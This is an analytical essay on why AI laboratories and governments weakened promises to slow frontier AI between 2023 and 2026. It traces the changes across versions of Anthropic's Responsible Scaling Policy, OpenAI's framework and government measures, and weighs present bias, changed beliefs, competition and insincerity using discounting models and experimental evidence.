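# Why AI slowdown commitments were relaxed: present bias, changed beliefs, competition or insincerity

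## The question and the four explanations

In September 2023, the AI company Anthropic made what its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) calls a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that commitment with a promise to delay development while Anthropic holds a significant lead over its competitors, or when those competitors can already show that they have the risk under control.

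Between 2023 and early 2026, other AI laboratories and several governments weakened, postponed or withdrew promises to restrain frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day). A slowdown commitment is a public promise to pause, delay or restrict AI development or deployment, or to impose rules that would do so, at a later date or if a stated condition is met. A relaxation is any weakening, postponement or withdrawal of such a promise, whatever the cause.

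If a laboratory or government promised to slow AI development and later took the promise back, an outsider can infer very little about its motive from those two facts alone. It may have been present-biased, changed its mind about the risk, given way to competitors, or never meant the promise.

### What each explanation claims

Present bias means giving extra weight to immediate drawbacks and benefits, beyond ordinary discounting of the future. On this account, the actor sincerely intended to slow down when the time came and learned nothing afterwards that gave it a reason to change course, but it gave the drawbacks of slowing down more weight once they were immediate. The account is false if the facts behind the plan changed enough to explain the reversal on their own, or if the actor never wanted to slow down.

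Another possible explanation is belief updating, in which an actor changes its plan because new evidence changed its estimates of the risks, drawbacks or timing. Learning that a pause would do little about a large danger weakens the case for pausing as surely as learning that the danger is small, so the evidence need not be reassuring. To refute this explanation, one would have to show that the actor's estimates had not changed since it made the promise, or had shifted in favour of slowing.

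Race pressure means changing a plan because rivals' conduct makes slowing alone less beneficial or more harmful to the actor. News that a rival has pressed ahead is also new evidence, so it could count as belief updating too. The natural convention is to count news about the technology as belief updating and news about competitors as race pressure. The rivals' conduct must also have been somewhat unexpected, because an actor that expected to slow down alone would have allowed for that before promising anything. Anthropic (2026) described such a disappointed expectation in the post that explained its new policy. It had hoped that by the time its models reached the most dangerous levels, governments would be coordinating the safeguards that no single company could manage. The race explanation fails if the actor would have relaxed its promise even if no rival had advanced.

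The last explanation is insincerity, which means the promise was cheap talk, an announcement that is easy to make and easy to abandon, and so need not reveal what the speaker intends. This doesn't require an outright lie. Anthropic (2023) wrote in the first version of its policy that the framework "will evolve over time", and wording like that leaves room for argument about how much anyone promised. A formal escape clause, which lets the promiser loosen a commitment under stated conditions, makes the same kind of flexibility explicit. Insincerity is false if the actor would have accepted a binding version of the promise on the day of the announcement. Refusing a binding version wouldn't prove insincerity, since a sincere actor might also refuse in order to stay flexible.

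### Quasi-hyperbolic discounting

Of these motives, present bias has the most exact theory behind it. The standard model is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, trace to a 1968 paper by the economists Phelps and Pollak. Those two used it to describe how much one generation cares about the next. Economists later applied it to one person's choices over time. Someone looking ahead from the present values a plan at

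U = u(0) + β [ δu(1) + δ²u(2) + δ³u(3) + … ]

where u(0) is the gain or loss felt now, u(1) the gain or loss one period from now, and so on. The ordinary discount factor δ, which is at most 1, applies once for every period of waiting. The present-bias parameter β applies once to everything that is not now. When β equals 1 the formula reduces to ordinary exponential discounting, in which each further period of delay costs the same proportion of value. When β is below 1, the whole future loses weight against the present, while a choice between two future dates depends on δ alone.

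Ordinary impatience, however strong, cannot make an actor reject a plan it accepted earlier. If a plan has a cost at time 1 and a benefit at time 2, and β is 1, its value at time 0 is δ times its value at time 1. Since δ is positive, the two values have the same sign, so a very impatient actor refuses the plan both in advance and on the day. With β below 1 the sign can change, because β discounts both the cost and the benefit at time 0 but only the benefit at time 1. Ericson and Laibson illustrate this with exercise, which has an immediate cost c and a later health benefit b, with δ set to 1. If b is greater than c, and c is greater than βb, the person prefers to nap today and exercise tomorrow, but when tomorrow comes, they prefer to put it off again.

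*Present Bias* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2015) gives a reason to treat the present as having a weight of its own. If someone who cares 1 per cent more about today than about tomorrow discounted exponentially, the daily 1 per cent would compound until a day one year away counted for only 0.026 as much as today. Nobody cares that little about next year, so noticeable impatience over short periods suggests that people give the present extra weight.

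Psychologists tend to use a hyperbolic curve instead, in which impatience declines gradually as the delay grows. Cheung (2024) describes how a person with this pattern prefers the larger, later reward while both rewards are far away, but switches to the smaller one at some point before it arrives. Under the β-δ formula, the switch comes when the cost is due, and nothing changes as a date moves from three years away to two. A promise that an actor drops long before it would take effect therefore fits the formula poorly, unless the actor has already started to bear some of the cost (hiring, security work, forgone computing time).

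The model also needs an assumption about whether the actor knows its own bias. A naive actor expects its future self to be free of the bias, promises in good faith, and is surprised each time it fails to follow through. A sophisticated actor foresees the problem and may look for a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that makes the plan hard or impossible to abandon later. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn economists against reading every commitment as a sign of such foresight, and more generally against attributing behaviour to present bias when it has some other source.

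### What counts as a reversal

A preference reversal occurs when an actor ranks two options one way in advance and the other way when the moment comes, with no new information and no change in circumstances. Most changes of plan involve no such inconsistency. Ericson and Laibson explain the distinction using "state contingent" preferences, which specify what the actor wants in each situation that might arise. Preferences are consistent if, in the situation that does arise, the actor wants the same choice it wanted in advance for that situation. They suggest asking a hypothetical question: what would you like to do on that later date if such-and-such is the case, knowing that your answer does not bind you?

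Suppose each laboratory had answered that question candidly on the day it made its promise. A laboratory that later changed its beliefs would have said, "If the pause turns out to achieve only half of what we expect, we won't pause." One that later yielded to competition would have said that it wouldn't pause if its rivals carried on. Both then did what they had said they would do, so neither reversed a preference. The insincere laboratory would have said that it had no plan to pause under any circumstances, so it was consistent too. Only the present-biased laboratory would have said that it would pause if nothing changed, and then failed to pause even though nothing had changed.

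### One switch, four causes

A small example lets us compare the four explanations. At time 0, a laboratory announces that it will slow down at time 1. If it does, it loses 6 units at time 1 and gains 10 at time 2, measured in whatever units it uses to compare money, safety and standing. We assume the discount factor δ is 1, so ordinary discounting plays no part.

For present bias, let β be 0.5. At time 0 both the cost and the benefit lie in the future, so β halves both. At time 1 the cost is in the present, so β halves only the benefit.

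In the other cases, β is 1. Under belief updating, the benefit of 10 comes from reducing the probability of a disaster whose harm is 100. The laboratory at first thinks slowing would reduce that probability by ten percentage points, but by time 1 it thinks the reduction would be five. Under race pressure, the laboratory's estimate of the danger stays the same, but rivals it had expected to slow down carry on, and their work undoes half the benefit. Under insincerity, the laboratory believed from the beginning that slowing would yield a benefit of only 5. It made the announcement to gain goodwill or avoid regulation, and because it could drop the commitment later without penalty.

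| Explanation | Value of slowing, seen from time 0 | Value of slowing, seen from time 1 | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | 0.5 × (10 − 6) = +2 | −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1 | Promise, then relaxation |
| Belief updating | −6 + 10% of 100 = +4 | −6 + 5% of 100 = −1 | Promise, then relaxation |
| Race pressure | −6 + 10 = +4 | −6 + half of 10 = −1 | Promise, then relaxation |
| Insincerity | −6 + 5 = −1 | −6 + 5 = −1 | Promise, then relaxation |

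The result does not depend on these exact numbers. Any β below 0.6, the ratio of the cost to the benefit, produces the switch in the top row. Changed beliefs or competition would produce a switch if they lowered the expected benefit below 6. The insincere laboratory would drop its promise even if doing so harmed its reputation, as long as the harm was less than 1.

An outsider who could read the middle columns would have no trouble. Outsiders see the last column.

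### Identification

Identification is the question of whether the available kind of data, however much of it there was, could distinguish one explanation from another. Someone who knows only that two numbers add up to ten cannot find them by measuring the sum more carefully. Similarly, a thousand more dropped promises would confirm that actors drop promises without showing which of the four explanations is right.

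The same problem arises in laboratory experiments, which have far better data than anyone has about AI companies. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, consider a worker who plans to do half of a task in the first of two periods but, when that period arrives, does 45 per cent of it on average. To estimate β from those figures, an analyst has to assume something about what the worker learned in between. Strack and Taubinsky try fourteen combinations of assumptions about learning and about how fast effort becomes unpleasant, and all of them fit the data perfectly. The implied β ranges from 0.15, a very strong bias towards the present, to 8.17, an implausibly strong bias towards the future. They also prove that, for a wide class of preferences, only a reversal that happens every time rules out a consistent planner who learns along the way.

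Neither exponential nor hyperbolic discounting could account for the pattern of choices that Casari and Dragone (2015) report in *Choice Reversal without Temptation*. They asked people for their plans, followed the same people over several dates, and found widespread reversals together with a demand for flexibility.

An experimenter can avoid this difficulty by asking all the questions at a single sitting. Montiel Olea and Strzalecki (2014) give the simplest version. A person prefers one unit now to two units next period, but also prefers two units two periods from now to one unit next period. The two choices differ only in how soon the units arrive, and no news can come between them because the person answers both at once. A press release about a promise and another issued some years later can't be compared in this way.

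### Several explanations at once

So far the example has given each laboratory a single motive, but real laboratories may have several. Suppose β is 0.8, the laboratory has cut its estimate of the benefit by a fifth, and rivals undo a fifth of what remains. Any one of these alone reduces the benefit of slowing from 10 to 8, and any two reduce it to 6.4. Both figures are above the cost of 6, so the laboratory keeps its promise. All three together reduce the benefit to 5.12, and the laboratory drops the promise. Since removing any one of the three would have saved the promise, it is more useful to ask how much each contributed than which was the real cause.

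Anthropic's own account of its change is similarly mixed. The company named three difficulties. Its tests could no longer show that a model's risk was low, but they did not show that it was high either. The political climate had turned against regulation. And the strictest safeguards looked very hard for one company to implement alone. The ambiguous tests are relevant to the changed-beliefs explanation, although Anthropic did not claim that the danger had shrunk. The difficulty of acting alone concerns both cost and competitors. According to Futurism (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, put the competitive side more bluntly when he told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

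The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some now consider safety commitments from any laboratory worthless. Stated reasons cannot settle that dispute, because no company is likely to announce that it found its promise unpleasant to keep when the time came, or that it had never meant to keep it. Official explanations will omit present bias and insincerity whether or not they played a part, so an analyst who relies on those explanations will overrate changed beliefs and competition.

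### Why the motive matters

Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and the example shows how badly a remedy can misfire when it meets the wrong motive.

The remedy for present bias is a binding commitment device. In the example, any penalty over 1 imposed at time 1 makes the present-biased laboratory slow down. A penalty imposed at time 2 must exceed 2, because β halves it too, so a vague prospect of lost reputation will deter less than it seems to. O'Donoghue and Rabin favour judging welfare from the long-run point of view, with β set to 1. By that standard the penalty benefits the laboratory, because it secures a slowdown worth 4. Anthropic instead adopted a more flexible system in February 2026. Semafor (2026) quoted an Anthropic board member contrasting the new system with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", an allusion to the commitment device Ulysses used.

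The same penalty would also make a laboratory that has updated its beliefs slow down, which by its new estimate means giving up 6 to gain 5. The penalty enforces a mistake if that estimate is right, and does not correct the estimate if it is wrong. In both cases, better evidence about the risk would help, from tests run by someone other than the laboratory, and perhaps also an escape clause tied to the results.

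A laboratory under race pressure also gives up 6 to gain 5 if it is the only one bound to slow down. If coordination gets its rivals to stop too, the benefit returns to 10 and the laboratory would slow down without a penalty. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models pauses between a leading developer and a follower six months behind, suggests that a leader can't pause alone for long. In the baseline case, the follower overtakes if the leader's solo pause lasts longer than about 12 months.

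Insincere commitments call for verification. The bluffing laboratory benefits from the credit it receives for announcing a slowdown, and outsiders who can check its conduct can withhold that credit until the slowdown happens. They can also penalize the laboratory for backing out, a penalty the bluffer in the example never faced. Slowing is still worth −1 to that laboratory, but that figure includes only its private gains and losses, and everyone else may have good reason to want the slowdown anyway.

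Recent proposals combine these remedies. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur, 2026) describes a plan that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published at the end of November 2026. The plan includes mandatory risk assessments and independent testing, which would improve the evidence. It would also provide verification by placing evaluators with employee-level access inside the companies, and its legal controls on the pace of development would bind every company at once. Someone unsure which motive is at work might reasonably want such a package. However, a legislature would have to pass a great deal at once, and if one motive dominates, much of the effort would go into problems the laboratories do not have.

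A wrong diagnosis also wastes time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) estimates how the effect of a one-month pause depends on when it starts during a period of rapid AI progress. In its benchmark model, a pause at the very start lowers cumulative hazard, the running total of catastrophic risk, by 0.117. The benefit shrinks as the pause starts later, and from about month 16 a pause does harm because it prolongs exposure to an AI model that is already dangerous. Later pauses can be better than earlier ones if stronger models make safety research much more productive. If earlier pauses are better, a year spent on the wrong remedy, such as binding laboratories that needed coordination or coordinating laboratories that were insincere, uses up the months when a pause would have done the most good.

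## What was promised and what was changed

Anthropic's promises are the easiest to trace because the company publishes each version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with a dated list of changes. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The first four contain a promise to pause, which Anthropic removed in the fifth. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since the first version, so the wording matters beyond Anthropic.

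### The pause promise of 2023

The first version, effective 19 September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Models at the time were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Each level had its own security rules and conditions for release. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it became able to build stronger models before it could follow the rules for them.

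Anthropic's promise would take effect when a test result triggered it, with no set date. The company would test for level-3 abilities each time a model's effective compute (the computing power used to train it, adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold, and every three months in any case. It designed the tests to give early warning, aiming for a sixfold margin of effective compute between the warning and the real danger. If a model triggered the warning before level-3 security was ready, Anthropic had to stop training while it worked out whether the test had been too cautious. If the test had been, Anthropic could write a new one, amend the policy and resume training. Otherwise it had to wait until the security was in place. The company expected its level-3 rules to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might start to matter within a year or two.

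To support its main promise, Anthropic also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could get through a pause, and to define level 4 and the warning-sign tests for it before it first trained a level-3 model.

The first version also had an escape clause in its main text, among the rules for amending the policy. Anthropic could envisage substantially loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a "clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, in a case where AI would help with the defence. Anthropic would act only in consultation with government authorities, and would publish its reasons as far as it could.

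An ordinary competitor could not have triggered that clause. According to a footnote elsewhere in the document, Anthropic compared the risk from its own models with a baseline that left out other companies' language models, to avoid a "race to the bottom", so a rival's dangerous model would not make a dangerous model from Anthropic acceptable.

### A wider exit in 2024

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 15 October 2024. It kept the main promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but changed many of the rules for carrying it out. One change made the policy stricter. Previously, Anthropic had to act only if a test gave a warning. Under the new rules, it had to make the case that a model was well short of a dangerous threshold, or else treat the model as having crossed it.

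Other changes gave Anthropic more room. It extended the maximum gap between rounds of full testing from three months to six, because it had found that the shorter gap forced its teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones. It also dropped the fixed sixfold margin. An early ability to self-replicate no longer automatically triggered stronger safeguards, only further testing and faster preparation.

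This version also let Anthropic try other measures before pausing. If a model needed level-3 safeguards that were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member in charge of the policy) could approve interim measures that gave the same level of protection. If those measures failed, which Anthropic thought unlikely, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). It would also stop training any new model at least as capable as one that needed level-3 security until that security was in place. Failing to meet the level-3 conditions for release did not require a pause in training. Anthropic also dropped the promise to manage its finances for a pause, and undertook instead to "set expectations with internal stakeholders about the potential for such pauses".

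The escape clause changed most. Anthropic moved it to a footnote to the rule on amending the policy and rewrote the conditions for using it. If another frontier developer passed, or was "on track to imminently pass", one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" for its own models. It reasoned that in that case "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own systems, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

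The 2024 footnote covered any frontier developer rather than a rogue state, and a serious risk rather than an imminent global catastrophe. Anthropic no longer had to consult a government before acting, and AI no longer had to be useful as a defence. Anthropic could now treat a rival's recklessness as a reason for weaker safeguards, which the 2023 footnote had ruled out. Anthropic did not list the wider clause among the notable changes in its changelog.

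In version 2.1, effective 31 March 2025, Anthropic repeated the headline promise but withdrew the older promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below. It explained in the changelog that capability thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels, and that it would instead reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

The withdrawn promise would have come due within two months, when Anthropic first released a model under level-3 protections. On the day of that release, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) pointed out in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had still not published a full definition of level 4. An Anthropic spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was outdated and referred him to the October 2024 revision. The company later said that its current policy did include thresholds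 for the next level up. It had added two in March, for help to state weapons programmes and for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered the detailed warning-sign tests, which were still missing. He is right about the 2023 wording, but Anthropic had publicly withdrawn the promise in its changelog seven weeks before it would have come due.

### Eight days in May 2025

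A laboratory that has promised to pause unless it meets a safety standard can weaken the promise by weakening the standard. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 14 May 2025, is relevant for this reason, although Anthropic changed only one thing in it.

The level-3 security standard was meant to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights, including criminal hackers, corporate spies and the company's own employees. In version 2.0, the only insiders Anthropic excluded were highly sophisticated employees compromised by a foreign state. In version 2.2, it excluded every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated" insider, defined as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Because this definition depends on access rather than skill, the standard no longer covered the employees best placed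 to steal the weights, though it still covered employees with no route to them. Anthropic argued in the changelog that the relevant dangers came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees capable of theft did not significantly affect the risk.

The standard came into use eight days later, on 22 May, the date that *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) gives for the company's announcement. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) identifies Claude Opus 4 as the first model released under it. Anthropic presented the move as a precaution, because it had not yet determined whether the model needed the protections. Under its own rules, however, failing to show that a model was safely below a threshold had the same consequence as crossing it. The company reported more than 100 security controls,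 such as requiring two people to authorise access to the weights and limiting how fast data could leave its systems. It said it still had work to do on more sophisticated insider threats.

Anthropic edited the standard just before having to meet it. The published texts don't establish whether keeping the older standard would have delayed Claude Opus 4. The company may have met that standard already, or interim measures might have covered the gap.

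### The end of the pause promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, dated 24 February 2026, used two columns to separate the measures Anthropic would take regardless of what other companies did from those it thought the whole industry needed to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It described the change as a response to a collective action problem among developers.

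The first column is fairly modest. Anthropic would maintain or improve its level-3 protections, publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and keep a public Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals it called "not hard commitments". The more demanding measures went into the second column, including security strong enough to stop well-resourced state attackers from stealing a model. Under the old policy, Anthropic had also promised to make an affirmative case for safety once a model could fully automate the work of a junior researcher. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic no longer makes this promise. A similar measure remains as a recommendation to the industry, but with a higher threshold.

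The update weakened Anthropic's promises about the future, but Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, stress that it did not lower any protection already in place. They also explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not follow. Now it starts from weaker ones and adopts stronger ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. The two approaches can lead to the same conduct when everyone behaves well, but they differ when nobody acts. In that case, the old text kept Anthropic bound until it gave a reason to be released.

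Anthropic replaced the pause with a narrower promise to delay, set out in an appendix on competitors. Under version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, if Anthropic is in the lead, it will delay until it either has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes that its lead is significant. If all its close competitors can already make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. The appendix contains no commitment to delay when rivals are close behind and less careful.

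The trigger is also much higher now. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined in version 3.0 as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. By version 3.4, the definition required either that models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or that AI progress had doubled in speed for reasons probably connected with automated research. In July 2026 Anthropic added that steady progress would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI tools. Under the 2023 policy, a model that could help a novice build a biological weapon would have been enough to stop training if the safeguards were not ready. Such a model does not trigger the 2026 policy's promise to delay, although Anthropic still promises safeguards against that danger.

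In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might consider pausing in other circumstances, a change it described as mostly a clarification. The company was already free to pause, and the change does not oblige it to. The current text goes a little further. Under it, Anthropic is to "strongly consider" a pause whenever one would make its models safer.

Anthropic got out of its old promise by rewriting the policy through the ordinary amendment procedure. That procedure required a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, approval by the board of directors, consultation with an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and publication before the change took effect. Its other way out was an escape clause in a 2024 footnote, under which it would have had to point to a particular developer's dangerous conduct and then campaign for regulation. Because Anthropic did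 not use the clause, it was never tested, and nobody learned which rival, if any, Anthropic would have named. People disagree about how firm the commitment to pause ever was.

### Seoul and OpenAI

Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. Each agreed to set thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. On its face, this is the industry's most widely shared promise to stop.

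The Seoul text gave the companies until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish their frameworks, but set no date for the promise to stop, which depends on the thresholds. It contains no exception for reckless rivals, but the companies hardly need one, because each sets its own thresholds and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic described the *Responsible Scaling Policy* as one of the ways it met the Seoul commitments. A company that fulfils a general promise through its own policy can weaken the promise by changing that policy, without any change to the Seoul text.

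OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI promised not to release a model whose risk it still rated "high" after safeguards, and not to develop further a model that it rated "critical". On 15 April 2025, it revised the framework so that it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

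This clause resembles the footnote Anthropic had adopted six months earlier, in 2024, but is stricter in two ways. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has crossed a threshold, whereas Anthropic could have acted on a forecast that one was about to. OpenAI also has to remain more careful than the rival whose conduct it cites. Anthropic's footnote set no such minimum, so a company following it could have matched the least careful developer in the field.

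Adding an exit to a promise weakens it, so the revision of April 2025 is a relaxation even if OpenAI never uses the clause. It is weaker evidence than a dropped promise, however. OpenAI reserved the right to act differently in a situation that it described in advance, which is compatible with perfectly stable preferences. (OpenAI's other well-known pledge, of a share of its computing power for safety research, was a promise to spend and not to slow.)

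In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, but the laboratories carried on. This does not count as relaxing a commitment, because the request came from outsiders and no leading laboratory had promised such a pause.

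### The governments

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it used emergency production powers to make companies tell the government when they trained very large models (initially, those using more than 10²⁶ computing operations) and share their safety test results. It did not require anyone to pause. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and Congress had no part in either decision.

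In Britain, the Labour Party went into the July 2024 election promising binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. It won, but in the King's Speech of 17 July, which sets out a government's planned laws, it said more cautiously that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on those developers. The list of bills published that day did not include an AI bill. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said legislation would come within the next year. By September 2026 the government had neither introduced a bill nor formally withdrawn the promise. Its AI update of 7 September listed no bill, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one.

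Of these actors, only the European Union put firm dates into law. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit and policing. The duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for most of these systems, and a year later for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. An amending law, in force since July 2026, moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The postponed duties do not restrict the training of frontier models, for which the Act has separate rules.

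Governments also changed what they were willing to say together. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in declaring that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that contained much less about such dangers, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. But no one at Bletchley had promised to slow AI down, and the governments there did not commit to any particular law.

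### Who made both decisions

A preference reversal is a change in one decision-maker's preferences. If Biden wanted the reporting rules in 2023 and Trump did not want them in 2025, the two men disagreed, but each man's preferences may have stayed the same. Trump's party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal the order, so in that narrow sense he carried out a plan by revoking it.

The two presidents' disagreement was not present bias, even though a state can be seen as a single continuing actor. Treaties and debts bind governments that did not agree to them, and a foreign partner who relied on American policy in 2023 has good reason to call the United States inconsistent. Phelps and Pollak also applied their formula to successive generations rather than to one person. But those generations would agree if they considered the choice from the same distance in time, whereas the two presidents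 would have disagreed at any distance. A statute in place of the executive order would have held one president to another's judgement, so it would not have been a commitment device, which holds an actor to its own earlier judgement.

The same difficulty applies to companies in a milder form. Dario Amodei has led Anthropic throughout, but new directors joined the board between 2023 and 2026, and Jared Kaplan replaced Sam McCandlish as Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. A board can change its decision because its membership has changed, even if no director has changed their mind. Still, no faction that had opposed the pause took over Anthropic in that period, whereas something like that did happen with the American order.

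The table applies this criterion to each case, along with three other features that affect what a relaxation can reveal.

| Case | Same decision-maker at both dates? | Due date? | Conditional? | A promise to slow, or only to regulate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause (September 2023, dropped February 2026) | Largely: same chief executive, some new directors | No | Yes, on capabilities outrunning safeguards | To slow |
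| Anthropic's promise to define level 4 (September 2023, dropped March 2025) | Largely | Before training a level-3 model | Yes, on reaching level 3 | Neither: preparation for a later pause |
| Anthropic's level-3 security standard (October 2024, narrowed May 2025) | Yes | No | Yes, on a model needing it | To slow, if the standard was not met |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024, text unchanged) | No second decision on the shared text | February 2025 for frameworks, none for stopping | Yes, on each company's own thresholds | To slow |
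| OpenAI's framework (December 2023, escape clause added April 2025) | Largely: same chief executive | No | Yes, on the risk rating | To slow |
| US executive order (October 2023, revoked January 2025) | No | Yes, for the reporting rules | By size of model | Only to regulate |
| UK frontier AI bill (July 2024, not introduced by the end of 2025) | Yes | None at first, then within a year of November 2024 | No | Only to regulate |
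| EU high-risk duties (in law August 2024, postponed July 2026) | Partly: same Commission president, new Parliament | August 2026 and August 2027 | No | Only to regulate |
| Bletchley and Paris (November 2023, February 2025) | Not in the US or UK | No | No | Neither |

Most of the rows cannot test why actors relax promises to slow down. The American order and the two summits fail as tests because the people involved changed, and the Seoul text fails because it has not been changed. OpenAI has made an exception for itself, but that is not yet a decision against slowing down. The European case has the best dates, and the same president led the Commission when it proposed the Act and when it proposed the delay. However, a newly elected Parliament voted on the delay, and the postponed duties mostly concern everyday uses of AI. The case can show something about how governments treat an approaching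 deadline, but rather less about frontier AI.

Anthropic's pause and the British bill are the cleanest cases left. Keir Starmer was prime minister when his government announced the bill and throughout 2025, when the bill failed to appear. Kyle moved to another post in September 2025, after most of the promised year had passed. The weakness of the British case is that the government never published the bill's text, so its requirements might have slowed developers considerably or hardly at all.

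Anthropic's promise was plainly about slowing, and its successive versions let us date each change to the day. Its weakness is that it had a condition instead of a date, and the company itself judged whether the condition was met. Anthropic did not record in its changelog that the old policy required it to pause in February 2026, so a pause may have been imminent or still some way off when it gave up the promise. Britain's promise did have a date, but no bill had appeared by then.

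## The case for present bias

Present bias can explain why an actor relaxed a commitment without assuming bad faith, new evidence or pressure from rivals. The actor meant to keep its promise, but the sacrifice weighed more heavily once it was immediate. Almost any broken promise can be described this way afterwards, so the explanation is only useful if it predicts when and how actors will relax their commitments.

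### What present bias predicts

Under the β-δ formula, a present-biased actor should relax its commitment just before the cost is due, even if it has learned nothing new, and should tend to postpone rather than cancel. The present-biased laboratory in the earlier example (a β of 0.5, a cost of 6, then a benefit of 10) values slowing down at −1 on the due date, but at +2 if it can start one period later. So it sincerely sets a new date. When that date comes, the calculation is the same, and it postpones again. A naive laboratory can repeat this indefinitely without ever deciding against slowing down.

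The same arithmetic makes distant promises attractive. A slowdown twice as large, costing 12 and yielding 20, is worth +4 while it is still in the future. The laboratory may therefore sincerely announce that it will cut this year's obligation and double next year's. If many actors reason this way, we would expect near-term obligations to shrink while distant ones survive or grow.

Present bias should lead an actor to seek a commitment device only if the actor knows it is biased. Seeking one is some evidence of present bias, though the actor may just want to reassure customers or persuade rivals to do the same. If it doesn't seek one, that tells us almost nothing either way, because an actor unaware of its bias would behave like an unbiased one.

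### People who revise their plans

The best-known demonstration of such a reversal is about snacks. In an experiment that Read and van Leeuwen published in 1998, people chose between a healthy and an unhealthy snack to receive a week later. When the week was up, the experimenters unexpectedly let them choose again. As Strack and Taubinsky summarise the results, about 50 per cent chose the healthy snack in advance and about 20 per cent on the day. Far more people switched to the unhealthy snack than away from it, whereas people who changed their minds at random would have switched both ways about equally. (Strack and Taubinsky reply that people may have learned something during the week, such as how hungry they were.)

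Choices about unpleasant work are a closer model for a slowdown than choices about snacks. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) reports a seven-week experiment in Berkeley with two dull jobs, transcribing lines of blurry Greek letters and clearing rows in Tetris. Each task took a little under a minute. In week 1, participants divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3 at several exchange rates, so that each task done early removed between half a task and one and a half tasks from the later date. In week 2, with the early work due that day, they divided the tasks again without seeing their previous answers. A lottery then picked one of the divisions, usually from the second round, and participants had to carry it out to earn a $100 bonus at the end. Since the bonus was fixed and nobody could borrow or store tasks, the choices mainly reflected when people wanted to work.

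The 80 people in the main sample assigned an average of 26.59 tasks to the earlier date when they planned ahead, but 24.12 when that date arrived, about 9 per cent fewer. The estimated β was about 0.89. Most of the same people also made choices about cash payments, and for those the estimated β was between 0.97 and 0.99, which is close to no bias.

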